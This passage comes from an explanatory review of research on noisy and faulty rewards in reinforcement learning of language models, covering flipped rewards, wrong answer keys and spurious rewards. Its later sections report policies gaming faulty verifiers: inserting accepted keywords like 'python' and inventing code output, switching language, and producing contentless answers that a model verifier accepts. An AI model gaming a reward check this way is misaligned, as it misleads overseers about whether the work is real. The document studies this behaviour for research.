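| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At flip rates up to 20%, the estimated loss is less than 1.1 points, the value of one validation problem. However, the intervals include losses of about three points, so the results do not show that noise at these rates is harmless. At 40%, the loss is clear. At 50%, the four runs differed so much that the interval includes impossibly large losses.

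The intervals also cover only variation between training runs. An average reward near 0.89 could easily shift by about 0.03 with another sample of 90 problems, although much of that shift would affect clean and noisy runs alike. Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have found a general tolerance threshold, despite their paper's title.

Ordinary training settings affected the score more than moderate noise did. The best score averaged 0.900 with clean rewards and 0.880 with 30% flips. With clean rewards, it fell to 0.829 when the policy sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and to 0.803 in a single run with a lower sampling temperature, which makes responses less varied.

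Qwen3 8B lost less than one point at a flip rate of 20%, where J is 0.6. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.2 points even though J was higher, at 0.7. One likely reason is that Qwen3 8B had nearly stopped improving on these short exercises by the evaluation, so slower runs could catch up. Qwen2.5-3B was learning harder problems and stopped at an accuracy of about 20%. The studies also differ in model and flip pattern, so comparing them cannot establish how much each difference contributed.

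The noise is also easier to tolerate because it is drawn anew each time an exercise is used. MBPP has fewer than 1,000 exercises, so training on 48 of them per step for 260 steps uses each one about a dozen times or more. With a flip rate of 20%, fewer than 1% of exercises will have received more wrong signals than right ones after 13 uses. A faulty test would give the same wrong result every time, so these experiments do not measure tolerance of recurring errors.

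Plesner and colleagues also counted complete solutions, since a program can earn a partial reward by passing only some tests. The share of programs that passed every test peaked at 81.4% with clean rewards, 81.0% with 30% flips and 75.6% with 40% flips. Pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 programs was completely correct, was 89.4% with clean rewards, 92.2% with 30% flips and 89.4% with 40% flips. Moderate noise did not appear to narrow the range of problems the policy could solve, but each figure comes from only two runs and uses each run's best checkpoint.

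### What survives a 50% flip rate

Even at a 50% flip rate, the rewards in this experiment retained some useful information. Responses without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, which Plesner and colleagues never flipped. For example, a correct program, a wrong program and a response without code receive rewards of 1, 0 and −0.25 before a flip and 0, 1 and −0.25 after it. The response without code ranks last both times, so training still teaches the policy to produce code.

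This could explain much of the learning at high noise rates, because many early responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Plesner and colleagues could not separate this improvement from better programming.

Clipping limits how far GRPO moves the policy in one batch, but it also stops opposite rewards from cancelling completely. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. These experiments set the upper clipping limit for this ratio at 1.28. If the ratio reaches 1.4, an advantage of +1 contributes only 1.28 to the objective, but an advantage of −1 contributes the full −1.4. Their average is −0.06, which discourages moving further from the earlier policy. Random rewards can therefore affect the policy even when the expected advantages are zero.

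### Why one comparison of false positives and false negatives failed

Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each with a single random seed. They again applied errors to whole groups, but with two independent draws. One draw determined whether to reject every correct result, and the other whether to accept every wrong one.

In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the false-negative draw produces four zeros and the false-positive draw produces four ones. GRPO makes no update in either case. If both draws occur, the rewards become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and every advantage changes sign. The probabilities are therefore:

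- clean advantages: (1 − FNR) × (1 − FPR)
- reversed advantages: FNR × FPR
- no update: FNR + FPR − 2 × FNR × FPR

Swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates leaves all three probabilities unchanged. So apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty, the design cannot show which kind of error is worse, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison by Rad and colleagues avoids this problem because they flipped responses independently.

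The failed comparison still shows how much results vary by chance. An FNR of 0.50 with an FPR of 0.15 gave a best reward of 0.860, and swapping the two rates gave 0.886. The two settings are practically identical, so single runs can differ by more than two points by chance. The one-run results for other models need the same caution. For example, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 with clean rewards, 0.678 with 5% flips and 0.643 with 20% flips.

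### Language models in place of the tests

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B using language models as verifiers, which made their own mistakes. The verifier read the policy's code and a unit test, then predicted whether the code would pass. They trained one policy with Qwen3 30B-A3B as the verifier and another with Qwen3 4B, and scored both policies by running the actual tests.

| Source of the reward | Best validation reward | Final validation reward |
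|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30B verifier | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4B verifier | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy trained with the 30B verifier came within three points of the best clean score. With the 4B verifier, the policy's unit-test score on validation exercises peaked early and then declined, while the verifier's reward on training exercises kept rising. This is the usual pattern of overoptimization, although the two curves come from different exercises. Plesner and colleagues did not identify a specific mistake that the policy learned to exploit.

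Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the results that really passed, so frequent false negatives cannot explain the weak result with the 4B model. The 4B model's main fault was accepting code that failed. Its published scores imply that between about 20% and somewhat over 40% of its passes were wrong, depending on the stage of training. Even so, the best validation reward of the policy trained with it was lower than the 0.817 average for policies trained with 40% group-level flips. A real verifier's errors can evidently do more harm than a high rate of random flips, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there was only one run per verifier.

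The share of wrong passes also depends on how many faulty programs the policy submits. Plesner and colleagues measured each verifier on programs from the policy it had trained, so their results reflect both the verifier's quality and the policy's. Running both verifiers on the same set of programs would separate the two.

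## Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer never changes, so training rewards the same wrong answer on every pass through the data. When an experimenter instead flips rewards at random and redraws the flips on each pass, the correct rewards for a problem usually come to outnumber the wrong ones.

Such an entry can mislead the policy only if the policy sometimes writes the wrong answer in the key. Suppose the policy gives the true answer with probability p and the listed wrong answer with probability w. For this question the false-negative rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is w/(1 − p), so

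J = −w/(1 − p).

When the reference answer is wrong, J is zero if the policy never gives that answer and negative if it does. With GRPO, a group in which no response gives it produces no update, because all the rewards are equal. Let w be the probability that a response gives the wrong reference answer. A group of eight responses contains that answer about 8% of the time if w is 1%, and 94% of the time if w is 30%.

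Questions with correct labels have a J of 1, so if a share m of all labels is wrong, the average J over the data is (1 − m) − m × w/(1 − p). If one in five of the policy's wrong responses to mislabelled questions matches the listed answer, the average J is 0.4 when half of the labels are wrong, 0.16 when 70% are, and zero when 83% are. Group-level flips bring J to zero at 50%. A policy can improve even when most labels are wrong, provided that what it learns from the correctly labelled questions carries over to the mislabelled ones, where a right answer never earns more reward than a wrong one.

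### Active and inactive labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive otherwise. They formally define an inactive label as one with zero probability under the policy. Since a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, a label is inactive in practice if it does not appear among the sampled responses.

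They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the labels. For inactive noise, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they took wrong answers from the policy's responses during training, because a label chosen in advance might never appear in those responses. The active labels therefore change with the policy, unlike a real answer key. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the starting model scored 24.8%.

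| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive noise, only 80 problems had a correct label, yet the policy gained 11 points. With 90% active noise, it ended below its starting score. Between 30% and 70% noise, scores under the two kinds of noise differed by less than two points on these tests. The difference was larger on three tests outside mathematics, where the averages at 50% noise were 57.2% and 49.1%.

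The drop of almost six points between 10% and 30% inactive noise is odd, since inactive labels only take problems out of use. A shortage of correct labels cannot fully explain it. When Yang and colleagues used 4,000 problems with 50% inactive noise, the policy had 2,000 correct labels but averaged 40.5%, less than it had reached with 720. The useless groups in every batch may have slowed training, or the runs may vary by several points.

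Early in training with 50% noise, the policy's most frequent answer became correct about as quickly on mislabelled problems as on the others. Only later did the mislabelled problems fall behind. Yang and colleagues explain this by the weights that all problems share, through which an update on a correctly labelled problem also helps with a mislabelled one. In their analysis, correct answers keep gaining on the listed wrong ones as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

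γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much an update on the former helps the latter. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. If every wrong label is inactive, G_n is zero and the limit is 100%. The analysis assumes that the policy initially finds the true answer more likely than the listed one, which is false when the key contains the model's favourite mistake.

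Yang and colleagues also used this early progress to repair labels. Their method replaces a label with the policy's most frequent answer if that answer has become more common during training and was also the most frequent on earlier passes. At 50% noise, it raised the mathematics average from 36.1% to 44.9% with inactive labels and from 35.5% to 41.9% with active ones. At 90% active noise, it reached only 25.1%, roughly the starting score. An older method from classification, which trains only on examples with a low loss, reduced the average at 50% active noise to 18.1%. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the responses to a problem earned the same reward, which is little evidence of whether the label is right.

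### Gains from wrong labels and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported large improvements in Qwen2.5-Math-7B from labels that were all supposed to be wrong, and from rewards unrelated to the response. The first result conflicts with the account above, under which an answer key with no correct labels should not help. The table gives the gains they reported on MATH-500.

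| Training signal | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| A single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random rewards | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Gupta and Joshi note that random rewards hardly helped Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse, and that the gains mostly disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME.

The results for wrong labels and random rewards need separate explanations. A wrong label rewards a response only if it gives one particular answer in a form the checker can read, so training on wrong labels also teaches the format. A random reward is decided by a coin toss for each response, so J is zero and there is no reason to expect the policy to improve.

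Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. If clipping limits each increase to 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in one update, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. They argue that Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

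Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived bounds on the clipping effect and concluded that it is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but this does not reliably make it more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen-based family, so they reject the idea that only contaminated Qwen-Math models benefit. Gupta and Joshi summarise this position as explaining the gains by model strength. However, Chen and colleagues tested mainly on MATH-500, so their results provide little evidence about new problems.

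The third candidate explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. This fits the finding in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that only correct rewards gave lasting gains on freshly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers that switch a model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. That criterion assumes part of what it is meant to show, because better formatting could also have corrected some of those answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes producing a known answer more often from gaining the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

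Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4%, nearly as much as random rewards had. Chen and colleagues mention other experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the studies differ too much in prompts, clipping and models to rank the explanations. Contamination explains well why gains are missing on fresh problems, but not why Llama improved. In any case, a 20-point gain by this model on this test is poor evidence that the reward contained useful information.

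### An audit of the incorrect labels

A simpler possible explanation for the gain from incorrect labels is that some of them were correct. Shao and colleagues had taken the labels from answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the answer key of DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang drew 20 of these labels at random and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised an equivalent form of the listed answer.

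They then re-verified the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its reference answer and listed all valid answers.
2. Math-Verify, an open-source answer checker, compared the supposedly wrong label with this list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that still looked wrong, to catch equivalent forms that the program had missed.
4. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added the error patterns they found to its instructions, and repeated the process on a new sample. In the final sample of 100 they found no errors.

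This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Zhu and Kang point out that an invalid answer on GPT-5 Pro's list can at worst remove a usable wrong label. Omitting a valid answer from the list is more serious, because it could leave a correct label in the "wrong" set.

The results of the two audits are hard to reconcile. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about once in 100 draws. Either the first sample was unusual or some correct labels remain. The final manual check supports the first explanation. It found no errors in 100 of the judge's decisions, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang claim only that at least 16% of the labels were correct.

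### The cost of wrong labels

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes over the problems, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. The policy trained only on wrong labels scored below the one trained on correct labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and 8.5 on the AMC, an easier American competition. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box.

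Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5.0 points on MATH-500 between true and incorrect labels. The removal of correct labels may not explain the whole increase in this gap, because the two studies did not use identical settings. Zhu and Kang could have isolated the effect by running the original labels in their own setup, but they compared the re-verified labels only with clean labels, format rewards and random answers.

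Random answers did the most harm. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its label, and the policy ended between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the starting model. This does not contradict the gain that Shao and colleagues found with random rewards, because they rewarded responses at random, while Zhu and Kang rewarded only those that matched a fixed number. The result suggests that labels the model rarely produces can be harmful when they are not mixed with correct ones. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of 16 happens to match the random number, its advantage is 3.87, the largest possible in such a group, so the only strong updates reward lucky guesses.

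Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. The average loss was 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 points at 100%, and the loss on MATH-500 was a little over three points at 50%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no noise level is safe. The evidence is weak at low noise levels, because they scored only one answer per problem, and a single problem on the two AIME tests changes the score on those tests by 1.7 points. Many real data sets have noise levels in this low range. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded mathematical reasoning steps.

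Wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the policy could solve. The policy trained on them beat the starting model when each had one attempt per problem, but with more attempts its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower. The policy trained on clean labels had a higher pass@k than all the others at every number of attempts.

The training records suggest that this happened because the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes. The policy could match them easily, so its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its responses became less varied, and their average length on the AIME problems fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Nearly all the labels were active, in Yang and colleagues' sense. Accuracy with wrong labels peaked at around step 200 of 600 and then declined, while accuracy with clean labels kept rising, so part of the final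 gap depends on how long training continued.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels. Dr. GRPO and TIS correct known biases in the update, DAPO and SAPO change how clipping works, and PGFC, the correction by Cai and colleagues, adjusts for a known error rate. TIS and DAPO also discard groups with equal rewards. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every test. All finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels, including PGFC, which was given the true error rate. Requiring a gain on every test is strict, but pass@k did not improve either, and the accuracy curves largely overlapped with GRPO's.

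All five methods keep the wrong label and change how the algorithm uses the reward. Yang and colleagues' method replaces the label, which may be why it gained 6.4 points at the same noise rate. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same data.

### Human errors in database queries

An answer key made from a model's own mistakes is close to a worst case for that model, and human annotators make different mistakes. Zhu and Kang therefore turned to Text2SQL, in which a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program runs the model's query and the reference query and gives a reward of 1 if the results match. If the reference query counts orders when the question asks for customers, the correct query is never rewarded.

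Researchers drew 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL data set. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. They then trained five models on the original and corrected versions, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. They tested the models on 498 questions in which the company Arcwise had already corrected 161 errors.

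All five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original data. On this test, 5.7 points is about 28 questions, so chance could explain part of a single difference, but it is unlikely to explain five in the same direction. PGFC, set to the 62% error rate, did not consistently help, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

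This is the best evidence in the dispute that ordinary annotation errors do real damage, and it comes from much larger models than the other experiments. The original version contains only 228 correct examples, so the damage may have come from having too few correct examples, from rewarding the models for wrong queries, or from both. Training on those 228 examples alone would separate the two causes and show whether a developer can delete doubtful labels instead of correcting them.

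### Little loss at 30%

Rahman and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about moderate noise. Before training, they sampled 96 responses to each problem they wanted to mislabel and replaced its label with the most frequent answer that the checker rejected. Their labels were therefore fixed, wrong and usually active, much like those of Zhu and Kang. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

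With up to 30% wrong labels, most combinations of model and subject performed about as well as they did with clean labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, but Llama models got worse with 50% or more, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

Rahman and colleagues connect this to how quickly a model's training reward stops rising. With only eight correctly labelled problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward kept rising for about 300 steps, and the model gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B's reward peaked after 55 steps, and the model gained 10.8 points. Combinations whose reward levelled off quickly with clean labels generally tolerated less noise. If eight problems teach a Qwen model nearly as much as 2,048 do, the 614 correct labels that remain at 70% noise are more than enough, as long as the wrong ones do not outweigh them.

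### Why the studies disagree

The two sides disagree partly because they define robustness differently. Zhu and Kang measure the distance from clean training, so a loss of two or three points supports their case that noise does harm. Rahman and colleagues count training as robust if the policy still improves and its curve stays near the clean one, which is consistent with a loss of that size. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible at 30% noise.

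At higher rates the difference is harder to dismiss, because both groups trained Qwen2.5-Math models on mathematics. Some of the wrong labels used by Rahman and colleagues may have been correct, since they relied on Math-Verify to decide which answers were wrong and do not report re-verifying them as Zhu and Kang did. Their selection rule could make this worse. If Math-Verify rejects a correct answer because of its unusual form, and the policy often writes it that way, that answer is a good candidate for the most frequent rejected one. If 16.4% of the wrong labels were correct, the share Zhu and Kang removed from their own data, a nominal noise rate of 70% would really be 59%, and 30% would be 25%. A correction of that size would shift the results but not fully explain them.

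The choice of problems also favoured the more optimistic results. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it could earn a reward on every correctly labelled problem. Zhu and Kang used problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had apparently answered wrongly, which are likely to be harder. On those problems, the policy can more easily reproduce its own wrong answers than find the correct ones.

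The training settings also differed. Rahman and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and a small KL penalty, while Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times as high and no penalty. The lower learning rate and the penalty both keep the policy nearer its starting point, which limits the harm that wrong labels can do. However, Rahman and colleagues went through their 2,048 problems about 15 times in 496 steps, compared with three passes for Zhu and Kang, so their policies had more opportunity to memorise the wrong answers.

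The scoring method probably matters less. Rahman and colleagues mostly averaged over 16 sampled answers, which can raise a policy's score just because its answers become more consistent, whereas Zhu and Kang scored each model's most likely answer. But Rahman and colleagues saw similar patterns when they repeated the noise comparison using the most likely answer.

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. The most useful test would be to train on the re-verified labels with Rahman and colleagues' settings and problem filter.

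### The objection to random flips

Zhu and Kang extend their criticism to the experiments in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions and the MATH-500 score fell by less than four points. They object that rule-based verifiers are deterministic, so real ones do not flip rewards at random. Their claim that correct labels hidden among supposedly wrong ones invalidate earlier findings does not apply here, because Lv and colleagues used no such labels and instead flipped the output of a working checker. Zhu and Kang also describe the result as learning from random rewards, although at a 40% flip rate correct responses still earn more on average than wrong ones.

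The objection about determinism is right about answer keys, but the more important difference between the two designs is how the error relates to the response. Lv and colleagues trained on each question at most about once, so it hardly mattered whether a flip would have recurred. A group-level flip rewards every wrong answer to a question equally, and the next flipped question does the same for unrelated answers, so the policy has nothing consistent to learn. A wrong label taken from the model's own mistakes rewards one answer that the policy already tends to give, and mistakes of the same type recur across questions.

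Flip experiments therefore remain informative about errors unrelated to what the policy tends to write, including random labelling slips across a large data set. Another advantage is that the experimenter knows J exactly. Gupta and Joshi resolve the conflict similarly, by treating random flips and model-aligned wrong labels as different kinds of noise. A developer who knows only that 20% of an answer key is wrong cannot tell which result to expect without checking how often the policy gives the key's wrong answers.

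## Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A wrong reference answer misleads the policy on one question, but if a verifier accepts any response with a certain feature, the policy can use that feature on every question. Egashira and colleagues built such errors into a verifier for arithmetic and compared them with random errors and with false negatives that the policy could learn to avoid.

### Decimal sums with a faulty verifier

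Egashira and colleagues used DAPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. They set the difficulty so that both models started with a success rate of about 20% and reached about 90% with a correct verifier. A program generated new problems throughout training, so none repeated. Over 500 steps, the policy wrote four responses to each of 32,000 problems.

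They tested these errors separately:

- Random errors flip the verdict on wrong responses, or on correct ones, with a probability of 20% or 50%.
- A format error rejects correct answers that contain the LaTeX symbol for starting a displayed formula, which the policy uses often. A second version rejects correct answers without the symbol.
- A language error rejects every correct answer in English.
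- A near-miss error accepts wrong answers close to the true one. With a 10% tolerance, any answer from about 940 to 1,148 passes for the sum above, which is 1,043.9201.
- A keyword error accepts any response that contains a chosen word, whatever its answer.

The table shows pass@1 on 500 new problems. The starting models scored 20.6% (Qwen) and 16.2% (OLMo) when sampled at the temperature used in training.

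| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the symbol | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

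Random errors and format errors mostly slowed training, an outcome Egashira and colleagues call a delay. For example, when the verifier rejected answers containing the formula symbol, the policy stopped using it and from then on received correct rewards. "Delay" is a favorable description of OLMo's results, because the policy still trailed by 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, and it is unknown whether it would have caught up after step 500.

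Even with the language error, both policies improved at arithmetic, but each also picked up an unintended habit. The false-negative rate started near 100% and fell quickly once Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which confused the program that detected the language.

With the near-miss error, the verifier accepted nearly every response by about step 50, so most groups had equal rewards and training plateaued. The policy could estimate the sum but no longer earned extra reward for getting the last digits right.

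When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy opened its response with the word and then worked through the sum as before, so its accuracy levelled off. When the keyword was "python", the policy adopted the whole style of answering in which that word occurs, and this ruined its arithmetic. It wrote something that looked like a Python program and invented the output, since it couldn't run code. In one response it gave −33.054 as the result of a sum that comes to 79.637.

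Training improved the policy less than the starting score suggests. At a lower sampling temperature, the untrained Qwen already solved 53.3% of the problems, only 11 points below the 64.3% plateau with "Certainly". The "Certainly" policy still solved 90.0% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the policy trained with a correct verifier, so it could solve almost as many problems but did so less reliably.

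Repeating the main runs with three random seeds changed the scores somewhat but not the pattern. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model behaved the same way in a shorter run.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To explain why one keyword caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain t,

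where the true advantage is the one that a correct verifier would produce. Suppose that one of four responses is correct, so its true advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the correct response and one wrong response contain the trigger, C is 0.58. If only a wrong response contains it, C is −0.58. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

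They tested this measure on phrases of three tokens that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. From 10,240 responses by the untrained model, they calculated each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a different phrase as the keyword. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true reward |
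|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Rewarded phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions, and training reached a plateau. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start of training. The policy rewarded for "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was less common at the start and dropped out of use, so training went about as well as with a correct verifier.

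Gupta and Joshi combine the two factors into a single predictor, conditional advantage times initial frequency, and report that the drop in accuracy follows it. This product is the average true advantage over all responses, counting responses without the trigger as zero. It indicates how strongly correct rewards alone would initially push the trigger's frequency up or down. However, it predicts damage only if positive and negative phrases are considered separately. In the table, damage increases with the product's magnitude within each group, but one of the two negative phrases produced the best policy and the other produced the worst. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors and do not multiply them.

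A developer could calculate both numbers before training, but only for a suspected trigger and with a trusted way to check the sampled responses. The experiment also provides little evidence about much rarer triggers, because every phrase already appeared in at least one in twenty responses.

How harmful an error is also depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the "python" error had no effect because the model never wrote the word. The near-miss error was worse for this model than for the others. Training collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, probably because the model could already produce nearly correct answers and received no extra reward for making them exact.

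In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors on only one side of the true answer. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided range probably teaches the policy to aim too high or too low, because the true answer is no longer in the middle of the accepted range.

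### Triggers that work only some of the time

With the keyword errors above, the verifier accepted every response containing the trigger. Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that worked only with a set probability. At 50%, the policy did not exploit "python", and training was only slightly slower than with a correct verifier. At 80%, Qwen at first seemed headed for collapse, but began to recover after about step 100 and reached a mediocre score.

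Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. That cannot be the reason, because conditional advantage, as defined above, uses the correct verifier's rewards and does not depend on how often the faulty one accepts the trigger. A more likely explanation is the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. A correct answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average when the trigger works 50% of the time and 0.8 when it works 80% of the time. Training therefore favors correct answers, and does so more strongly at 50%. When the trigger always works, a wrong answer that includes it earns as much as a correct one.

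Some systematic errors are hard for the policy to exploit. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a chosen range. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the errors only slowed training. Ranges around 300 tokens did more harm, apparently because the policy's responses tend towards that length even without the error.

### What occasional access to a correct verifier repairs

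A correct verifier may exist but be impractical to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tried using one at regular intervals and the faulty one in between. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier at one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, this only postponed the collapse slightly, and the correct verifier was needed at every second step to prevent it.

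In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the training steps that used it had no effect. The policy learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier, which explains why the result looks like slower training. Because the policy usually keeps the trigger, a developer should not expect this method to remove the unwanted habit from the finished model.

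### Rule-based and model-based verifiers for mathematics

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors in their experiments, whereas Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, examined errors that mathematics verifiers make naturally. Huang, Zeng and colleagues collected responses to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o judge whether each final answer matched the reference. Human annotators almost always agreed with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

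They measured precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Recall is therefore 1 minus the false-negative rate. On responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, three common rule-based verifiers all had a precision of about 99% or more. Recall was lower and depended on the verifier and the problems:

| Rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
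|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

One rejected answer was 45° where the reference answer was π/4, although the question asked for an angle. Recall was also lower for stronger models, partly because they solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. On general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

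A language model can recognise such equivalent answers. Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two types. The rule checks each response first, and the model checks only those that the rule rejects. This saves computing time and raises recall, but it also means that the model can only add acceptances. If the rule makes almost no false positives, nearly all of those that remain come from the model:

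combined FPR = rule FPR + (1 − rule FPR) × model FPR on rejected wrong responses.

They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a verifier, using about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On responses that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. By these measures, the fine-tuned verifier was also better than the rule alone. About one in six of the rejected responses was correct, so the precision and recall figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 5%.

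### One verifier exploited, another not

The order changed during training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same DeepScaleR problems, changing only the verifier. At regular intervals they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems and compared the verifier's reward with a reward based on GPT-4o.

With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and the GPT-4o reward stayed close until about step 450. Then the training reward jumped, the GPT-4o reward fell steeply, and accuracy on the test problems collapsed. The policy had learned to produce answers with no mathematical content that the verifier accepted. The best score before the collapse, averaged over six tests, was 55.6%, hardly better than the 55.0% reached with the rule. Training with the original verifier, before fine-tuning, did not collapse in the same set-up.

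It happened again with other data. On Skywork-OR1 the rewards separated at about step 400, and on science questions after about 200 steps. General-Verifier, a model-based verifier from another group, did better than the rule in both settings:

| Verifier | Skywork-OR1 runs, six mathematics tests | Science runs, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rule with General-Verifier | 60.6% | 45.0% |
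| Rule with the fine-tuned verifier | 55.5% | 35.9% |

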